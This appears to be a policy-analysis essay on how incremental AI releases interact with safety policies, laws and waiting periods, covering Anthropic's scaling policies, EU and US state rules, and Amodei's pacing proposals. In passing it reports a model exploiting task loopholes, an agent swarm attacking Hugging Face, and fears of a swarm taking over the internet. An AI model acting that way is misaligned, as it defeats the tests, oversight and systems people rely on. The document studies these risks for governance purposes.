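Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule that would apply to all companies. A safety checkpoint stops development at a dangerous level of capability until the developer can show that it has the model under control. A speed limit restricts how fast developers may advance before they reach that level. Neither rule depends on whether a particular release is small. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased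 the computation used for new models.

Small releases also help fund the next ones, since part of the revenue goes into training stronger models. Rodriguez points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Steady updates protect a company from this. Selling in small steps may therefore speed up the race even if no single product startles anyone.

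Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows others that something is possible and they rush to reproduce it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own. Small steps seem to have less of this effect than large jumps, because a slightly better version of a familiar product reveals little about what is possible.

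The most serious objection is that small public steps can hide a large private lead. They give the public time to prepare only if the developer's best internal models also improve in small steps. In the ratchet, one developer could train a model at 180 in the first month and spend two years selling weaker versions of it, each 5% better than the last. Customers and governments would gradually adapt to the weaker versions while the company used the strongest one for its own research. If it then dropped its promise, it could release the rest of the gain in a day.

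### How much followers gain from each release

Chinese developers provide one test of the claim that someone else would soon take the same step. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that we can learn little about restraint from this gap. The relevant gap, they argue, is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down, and its size depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from following the United States.

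A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, which reasoned in two steps:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Given how capability has grown with computation in the past, this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
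2. Distillation, or training on the answers of American models, recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. This figure rests on scarce evidence, such as distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The ChinaTalk article suggests that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because followers can also buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months later, copy proven methods, and steal secrets. The author would also add about two months to the estimated American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

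The result is sensitive to the figure for computing power. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to the lead, a 16-fold advantage that gives 13 months implies 3.25 months per doubling. Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, which would give a lead of only about 10 months and leave less than 4 months to attribute to distillation. Parrack also estimates that a single leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. That would give a lead of about 6 months, which is no larger than the gap Epoch observes and leaves nothing to attribute to distillation. These ratios measure different things, and it is unclear which best predicts a lead.

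Other estimates are similar but no more certain. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months and quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that it could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a figure of nine months.

Some developers and analysts doubt that distillation matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and credits the large gains to later reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what Anthropic had disclosed about three Chinese companies' use of Claude and judged the impact "very mixed".

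*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, provides the best evidence that followers care about individual releases. The Chinese company MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. This shows how much the company wanted the newer model, but does not measure what it learned from it. The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but SCSP cautions that this does not prove distillation was the cause.

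If the higher estimates are roughly right, Chinese developers would not soon take most steps anyway. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who can catch up with the boat but can't overtake it. In the ratchet, they would have a new model to learn from every two months, whereas before a single jump they would have only an old one for two years. Similarly, the ChinaTalk article concludes that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

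Followers' progress may come to depend less on public releases. Hindustan Times reports that the founder of ByteDance, a large Chinese internet company, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because the technique would make it difficult to surpass the frontier. Anthropic's new defences could also make a public release less useful to followers. They have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

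The claim is much more plausible for the leading American companies. Their best models are often only a few months apart, so each company can fairly say that a rival would soon have released something similar. But the evidence from China suggests that if they all stopped together, the next step would take considerably longer.

### The heap and the self-torturer

Two philosophical puzzles explain why a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, begins with a single grain of sand, which is not a heap. Adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, but if it never does, a million grains are not a heap either.

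A promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier can fail in the same way. A model no better than GPT-4 is not a meaningful advance on it. If one more small improvement never makes the difference, then no model will ever be a meaningful advance on GPT-4, which is absurd. The usual lesson is that a vague word can mark a real difference even if nobody can say exactly where that difference begins. People who need a definite boundary can choose one, as legislators do when they set a voting age.

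The sorites paradox is about the meaning of a word, and the philosopher Warren Quinn described a related problem about choice in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so moving up always seems worthwhile. By the end he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

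The man makes no obvious mistake in any particular week, but his preferences are circular. He prefers each setting, with its payment, to the one before, yet he prefers the first to the last. Quinn's remedy is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. The exact setting is partly arbitrary, since 200 may be no better than 201. When the man reaches that setting, one more step will look as attractive as the earlier ones did, but he should refuse it because nothing has happened that he didn't foresee when he made the plan.

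A single AI developer should set a level of capability at which it will stop, or pause until certain safeguards are ready, and measure progress toward that level from a baseline that stays the same across releases. It should also decide beforehand which discoveries would justify changing the plan. The small improvement from one model to the next cannot be one of them, because it was predictable from the start.

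Quinn's man can try the higher settings before he begins and so learn roughly where the pain becomes too much, but nobody can sample the effects of a future AI system. A developer therefore has reason to stop earlier than its best guess suggests. Unlike Quinn's man, it can sometimes reverse a release by withdrawing the model from sale, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 in its API, but it cannot take back published weights or what rivals have already learned.

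The remedy does not apply directly to several competing developers. Suppose several people can turn the same dial, and whoever turns it gets the money while everyone feels the pain. If one person stops at 200, they give up the income while the others keep raising the current. Similarly, a developer with an excellent plan for itself may still have no control over how far the frontier advances. The developers therefore need a stopping point that binds all of them and a way to check that the others are keeping to it.

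The two developers in the ratchet have something like this by accident, because if either one stops, the other can take only one more step. A third developer that had made no promise would undo it, since the other two would feel they had to abandon their promises or lose customers to it. How many companies a joint plan needs to include therefore depends on how many could keep advancing alone. If the higher estimates of how much Chinese developers gain from American releases are right, an agreement among a few American companies would slow most of the field for a while. If Chinese developers gain little, the agreement would have to include them.

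## Safety rules triggered by the size of a step

Some safety rules already compare new models with a baseline that stays the same across several releases. Full safety testing is slow, since it can include attacks by experts, trials with human participants and work by outside evaluators. New versions now appear every couple of months, so safety policies and laws need a trigger that identifies which ones require new tests. If the trigger is too sensitive, staff rush the tests, but if it is too loose, a model can become dangerous through a series of updates that nobody examined closely.

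### The fourfold rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, split testing into two stages. Staff began with a preliminary assessment, which asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive one. A model counted as notably more capable if either of these conditions held:

- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, it had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold or larger rise in effective compute.
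- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

If neither condition held, Anthropic did not have to test further. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Anthropic defined a fourfold rise in effective compute as the improvement a developer would get by training the baseline model with four times as much computation. It called how to measure effective compute an open research question and said it might switch to another metric. It had no comparable measure for improvements made after pretraining, so it used calendar time for those.

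The six-month condition was probably stricter than the condition of a fourfold rise in effective compute. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which computation and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. Elapsed time is a crude measure, because six months of intense work counts the same as six months of very little. But it is hard to dispute, and it became more useful as developers relied more on post-training.

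A comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to identify the main ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, test it without its safeguards, and forecast how further training might change the results. If the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, set the interval at three months. Anthropic admitted that it completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months in October 2024. It said the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. This is reasonable, but the change also doubled the time in which small gains could build up before anyone had to look at them together.

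### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. The company's *System Card Addendum* (2025) concluded that the new model met neither condition relative to Opus 4, so the policy did not require new tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran some anyway. The table shows selected results.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software repairs, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
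| Hacking challenges, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speed-up in a code optimisation task | 72.65× | 58.47× |

These results look like a small step. Some scores rose and others fell, and the difference in creative biology is far smaller than each score's 0.09 margin of error. Anthropic seems to have classified the model correctly.

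However, the evidence is limited to automated tests. Anthropic left out trials with human participants, attacks by experts, its survey of how staff used the model, and new testing by government partners. It also did not publish an estimate of the gain in effective compute, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was just under the fourfold threshold or far below it.

The addendum also describes two changes that a capability trigger such as the fourfold rule would not have required anyone to check for. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 in simulated conversations. On some tests it was slightly more inclined to exploit loopholes in a task instead of doing the work.

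### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose each new release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The baseline then determines whether the fourfold rule ever applies.

| Release | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Compared with the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 1.5 |

If the developer compares each release with the last fully assessed model, the fourth release passes the threshold and needs a comprehensive assessment. That release becomes the new baseline, and the next assessment is due at the eighth. If the developer compares each model only with the one before, no release passes the threshold, although the eighth has nearly 26 times the effective compute of the original.

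For steps of size s and a threshold of K, an assessment is first required at release number ln K / ln s, rounded up. Steps of 1.1 would allow 14 releases without an assessment. Anthropic's six-month limit prevented most of this delay. With a release every two months, it would have required an assessment by the third release, however small the steps were.

Version 2.2 used the safer baseline, the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Only another comprehensive assessment, including one ordered by the Responsible Scaling Officer, could reset it. Neither the policy nor the addendum specifies whether voluntary tests like those on Opus 4.1 counted. The natural reading is that they did not, since they left out much of what a comprehensive assessment required. If they had counted, the company could have moved the baseline forward with little effort by running a few automated tests.

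A fixed baseline also makes the gain easier to measure, because a fivefold gain can usually be distinguished from noise, while a 1.5-fold gain may be too small. However, the new model may saturate the old tests, which then understate the gain.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the fourfold rule on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly available model and any internal model that could pose significant additional risks. If it releases a model between reports that it judges "significantly more capable" than the models in the latest one, it must publicly discuss how the new model changes the analysis. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this judgement.

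The baseline was fairly stable under version 3.0, because it changed only when Anthropic published a new Risk Report. Version 3.3 changed that rule on 26 May 2026, two days before the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Under the current wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic compares a new model with all models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, even if only in a system card.

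Since Anthropic publishes a system card with most major releases, the baseline can now move with nearly every one. In the example above, each model would be only 1.5 times ahead of the last, so none might count as significantly more capable. This does no harm if the risk analysis in each system card is thorough, because the public then gets the analysis the rule is meant to produce, but it is a problem if the analysis consists mainly of the finding that a model is not much better than its predecessor. The policy does not specify how thorough an analysis must be to serve as a baseline.

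The Risk Reports provide a second check because they cover every public model, regardless of the size of the step, but they can cover a model late. Since July 2026, a report may describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report came out six months after the last, a model released the day after the last report's cutoff could go about seven months without appearing in one. At one release every two months, customers could have three further models by then.

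Anthropic gave up a numerical threshold, a fixed baseline and a duty to carry out full tests. In return, the public gets regular reports on all models together, which are better suited to detecting gradual change. The reports also include some models that the company uses only in-house. The new rule requires less guesswork about effective compute, which Anthropic had never found a settled way to measure.

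Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much one trusts the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, but outsiders could at least have accused the company of missing a fourfold threshold. It is much harder to show that Anthropic was wrong to call a model's improvement insignificant.

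### A threshold for the pace of progress

A developer can speed up greatly without making a large step in any one release. Anthropic's policy covers this with a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have crossed it with a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

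Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to meet it requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. The comparison with past progress prevents the company from gradually accepting a faster, AI-driven pace as normal. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

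Even so, it was hard to tell when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it, though Anthropic had concluded they had not. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards Anthropic's view.

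On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the filing was about the company's pace.

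Letting Anthropic rely on expectations is sensible, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, and Anthropic has withheld some of them.

It is also unclear what the finding requires Anthropic to do. Several of its duties apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross this threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. If the company has crossed the threshold but no current model has, those duties may not yet apply. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

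### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was not alone in replacing numbers with words. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with thresholds in effective compute and later dropped them.

| Developer | Early trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning (2023) | "Significantly more capable" (2026) |
| OpenAI | More than a twofold rise, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address (2025) |
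| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (2025) |

If each release were a 1.5-fold increase over the last and the baseline stayed fixed, the early thresholds would have required OpenAI to test the second release, Anthropic the fourth and Google DeepMind the fifth, leaving aside the time limits. None of the companies showed that its threshold matched a particular increase in danger.

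The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks of reaching it. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially raise the frontier, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. OpenAI lists incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities increase by an "unexpectedly significant" amount.

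This trigger has an advantage over a simple measure of size because it connects testing to a particular danger. The wording about updates is weaker because a developer has to test an update to learn whether the gain was unexpectedly large. Also, a large gain that the developer expected would not fit the example, although the general rule might still cover it.

OpenAI's answer is to run automated tests often and more thorough ones when the results justify them. It cited more frequent releases as one reason for updating the framework. This approach works only if the automated tests can detect the gains that matter. OpenAI also still decides which models are frontier models, as it did with GPT-4.1.

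Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A model that learned to operate a computer might therefore need one even if it did no better on any existing test. But the rule does not specify whether the increase is measured against the last version assessed or the most recent version. If it is the most recent version, the company could again release small updates indefinitely without a new assessment.

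Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* described it as an improvement overall, but found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

### California and New York

These companies wrote their own rules and can change them. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has imposed some legal duties since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

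The total therefore accumulates across versions. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then updates it four times, using 0.3 × 10^25 operations each time. After the fourth update the total is 10.2 × 10^25, and the model is legally a frontier model even though no single update was large.

Once a model is above the threshold, applying the law requires judging the size of each change. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish all this in a system card.

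The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The developer must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which makes the framework stronger than a voluntary promise. But a company can avoid much of the risk of a penalty by choosing a vague test, and two companies can treat the same change differently.

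Developers keep these legal duties partly separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles its obligations under Californian and European rules. Anthropic likewise addresses the Californian definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. A version can therefore fall below the trigger in a company's safety policy and still need a report under the law.

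New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have treated some distilled models as frontier models if the developer spent more than $5 million on computation. This would have been useful for covering cheap models that inherit the abilities of expensive ones. Lawmakers later brought the act much closer to California's law, including its duty to report on substantially modified versions, a term that neither law defines. New York is also creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

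### The European Union

The European Union avoids part of this problem by treating a developer's successive updates as one model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (risk on the scale of a whole society or market) if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

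Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. It remains the same model however the developer changes it afterwards, whether or not it is already on sale, so a company cannot avoid its duties by fine-tuning an old base model and renaming it. But a new pretraining run produces a new model, even if customers can hardly tell it from the last one.

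Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. The rule is easy to apply when both figures are known, but it measures only computation, and a company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

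When developers update their own models, they may not have to repeat the whole risk assessment. The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the act, allows a shorter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different risks or know of any other change that would make the model more dangerous. The developer can then skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders.

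The reference model must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the code was published. This seems to prevent a company from comparing each new model only with the last and never carrying out a full assessment. Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code combines a fixed baseline with a time limit, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. Developers still judge which differences are negligible and which risks are materially different, subject to review by the EU's AI Office.

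### SALT II and the SS-25

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle a similar question with numbers. SALT II, an arms control treaty they signed in June 1979, banned new types of intercontinental ballistic missile, except for one new light missile on each side. Both countries wanted to keep modernising their existing missiles, so the negotiators had to define how much a missile could change before it became a new type.

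They chose a fixed baseline, the missiles that either side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of propellant from those missiles. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of the warheads and related equipment it could carry) differed by more than 5%. Because the baseline stayed the same, neither country could legally build a new missile through a series of 4% changes.

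In the early 1980s the Soviet Union declared the SS-24 to be its one permitted new missile. It then tested another, the SS-25, and described it as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The American government reported a probable violation in 1984 and a definite one in 1985, mainly because it estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%. The Soviet Union maintained that the increase was within the limit.

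The treaty was far more precise than any of the AI rules, but each side still had to rely on its own figures. American estimates of the SS-13 depended partly on old tests, and American officials complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the data its missiles transmitted in flight. The Soviet Union could also choose which old missile to compare the SS-25 with. AI developers have similar advantages, since they hold most of the data and can often choose what to compare a new model with. There is also no agreed unit for AI capability, whereas both superpowers could measure a missile in metres and kilograms.

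The treaty never entered into force, though both countries had said they would observe its limits. President Reagan cited Soviet violations, including the SS-25, when he announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by them.

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, changed both the definition of a new type and the means of checking it. It raised the limits on changes in length and launch weight to 10%. An increase in throw-weight made a missile a new type only if it was at least 21% and the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5%. The treaty largely banned the encryption of flight-test data and required each side to share the data and declare the characteristics of its missiles. The Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. The two treaties did not measure throw-weight in exactly the same way,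 but a difference of 67% is hard to reconcile with the earlier treaty's limit of 5%.

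## Pauses and waiting periods for models that advance the frontier

Some safety policies and laws measure how large a step a new model is, mostly to determine which models a developer must test or report on. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began using a similar judgement to decide when to slow down. Dario Amodei explained the reasons in one essay and announced the measures in another eleven weeks later.

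### The case for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Pacing, as he used the word, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have. It does not mean halting training.

Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down after AI began to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement) and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but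 no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first. None of the steps, as he summarised them, depends on whether a particular model advances the frontier.

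### The measures of 30 November

The second essay brought that question in. It combined steps Anthropic was taking alone with proposals for a law, and they have different triggers.

| Measure | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before capability research | End of training for a model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days |
| Proposed legal wait for all frontier companies | A much more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it |
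| Delay of Anthropic's next pretraining run | None, a single decision | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic's hold on general release | A new frontier model | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

During the 14-day wait, Anthropic's staff can do capability research only with older models. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that this work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. So safety researchers get a head start of up to two weeks. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control. He called the wait an experiment and, according to The Straits Times, may lengthen it.

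Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Meanwhile, the company moved dozens of people from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security issues and replaced some outside software with its own.

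Smaller-scale research continues while a pretraining run is delayed. Anthropic can also keep upgrading its existing base models, because developers now get much of their improvement from post-training. The delay therefore postpones the next large jump in capability more than the next incremental improvement.

News reports disagree about which models Anthropic has held back from general release. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the release of new advanced models, while Business Today wrote that it had put off only some of them. According to the essay, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)". This mostly resolves the disagreement, since the pause covers new frontier models as a class and "some" refers to the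 launches it has delayed. Anthropic could still release a cheaper model that it does not consider a frontier model.

Johnson's article also describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but they apply to pretraining. The release hold has no set end date and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic found that these fell short of what more capable models require. Separately, the company limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

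Amodei's proposed law would go beyond waiting periods. One option is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Another, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Neither option requires anyone to judge the size of a release. Amodei preferred blocking models because it rewards companies for making their technology safer, and he suggested that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted.

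### What would count as an advance

Whether the 14-day rule covers a model depends largely on whether the model "advances the frontier". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the phrase from Amodei, but neither that report nor the other coverage of the essay mentions a definition, a baseline for comparison or a minimum gain. None of the coverage names an outside body that decides which models the rule covers, so the decision is Anthropic's by default.

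The most sensible baseline for this rule is the best model Anthropic already has in-house. The wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build the next, and the speed of that loop depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers already use. If the baseline were the best public model from any developer, Anthropic could skip the wait whenever a rival's public model was better than its new one, even though the new model would speed up Anthropic's own research just as much.

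The minimum gain that counts as advancing the frontier also matters. Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5 as a non-frontier model despite its nominal lead on Anthropic's index. If it followed that precedent, a model about as capable as its predecessor would go into capability research without a waiting period. Doing this once would do little harm, but a series of such models could all avoid a waiting period unless Anthropic compared each with the last model that had gone through one.

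That risk is greater if the proposed law is triggered by a "much more capable" model, as Business Today puts it, because a company could then avoid the wait by training in small steps. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describes the trigger as a model with increased capabilities, which would require a wait for nearly every new model.

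Whether a model has to wait also depends on which abilities the rule counts. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are one underlying model with different safeguards. According to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026), Anthropic deliberately limited its training in some skills that could directly speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. Such a model would have to wait under a test of general capability, but might not under a test of AI research skill, which is the skill the rule is about.

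Even the starting date is open to interpretation. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A company that post-trains several versions of a model could start the 14 days at the first usable version, which would let staff use the final version immediately. It could also start them at the last version, but staff could then use the early one in the meantime, unless the rule covers both.

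### How much time a wait would gain

Staff can continue their research with the previous model during a wait, so how much the wait hinders them depends on how far behind that model is. Anthropic's index was rising by 28.8 points a year, according to the faster of its two spring estimates. At that rate, it would rise about 1.1 points in 14 days, 4.7 in 60 days and 7.1 in 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the index as putting Mythos 5.2 a little under five points ahead of Mythos 5.1. A 60-day wait would therefore keep researchers roughly one such point release behind, and a 14-day wait less than a quarter of one.

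Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress could accelerate to estimate the cumulative effect of waiting periods. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. They are still modest because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

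Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, even the proposed 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year. The figures come from a single forecasting model, and nobody can yet check them against experience. But the reasoning behind them is sound, and it applies most strongly to incremental progress, because a company loses less by using the old model for longer when the new one is only a small step ahead.

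A separate benefit of waiting is time to study the new model. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some closer inspection. A study as long as METR's at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

### The autumn releases

Several companies released strong models while Amodei was making his case.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
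| 12 September | Amodei publishes the first essay |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI presents GPT-6 Sol minutes later |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus discloses a delay to pretraining |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
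| 30 November | Amodei publishes the second essay |

A hold on all frontier advances would have applied to Fable 5.2, even though its version number could suggest a routine update. In a passage of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote that Claude 5.2 had "higher general capabilities than our previous capability frontier". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), credited the model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, among other achievements.

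The size of the advance depends on the task. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, measures whether the maintainers of open-source software would accept a model's changes. Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on it, 49.1% to 45.5%. But when Anthropic had about 1,000 agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, agents running Fable 5.2 finished in 30 hours. The same setup with Opus 5.5 had completed 26% after 18 hours and made almost no further progress.

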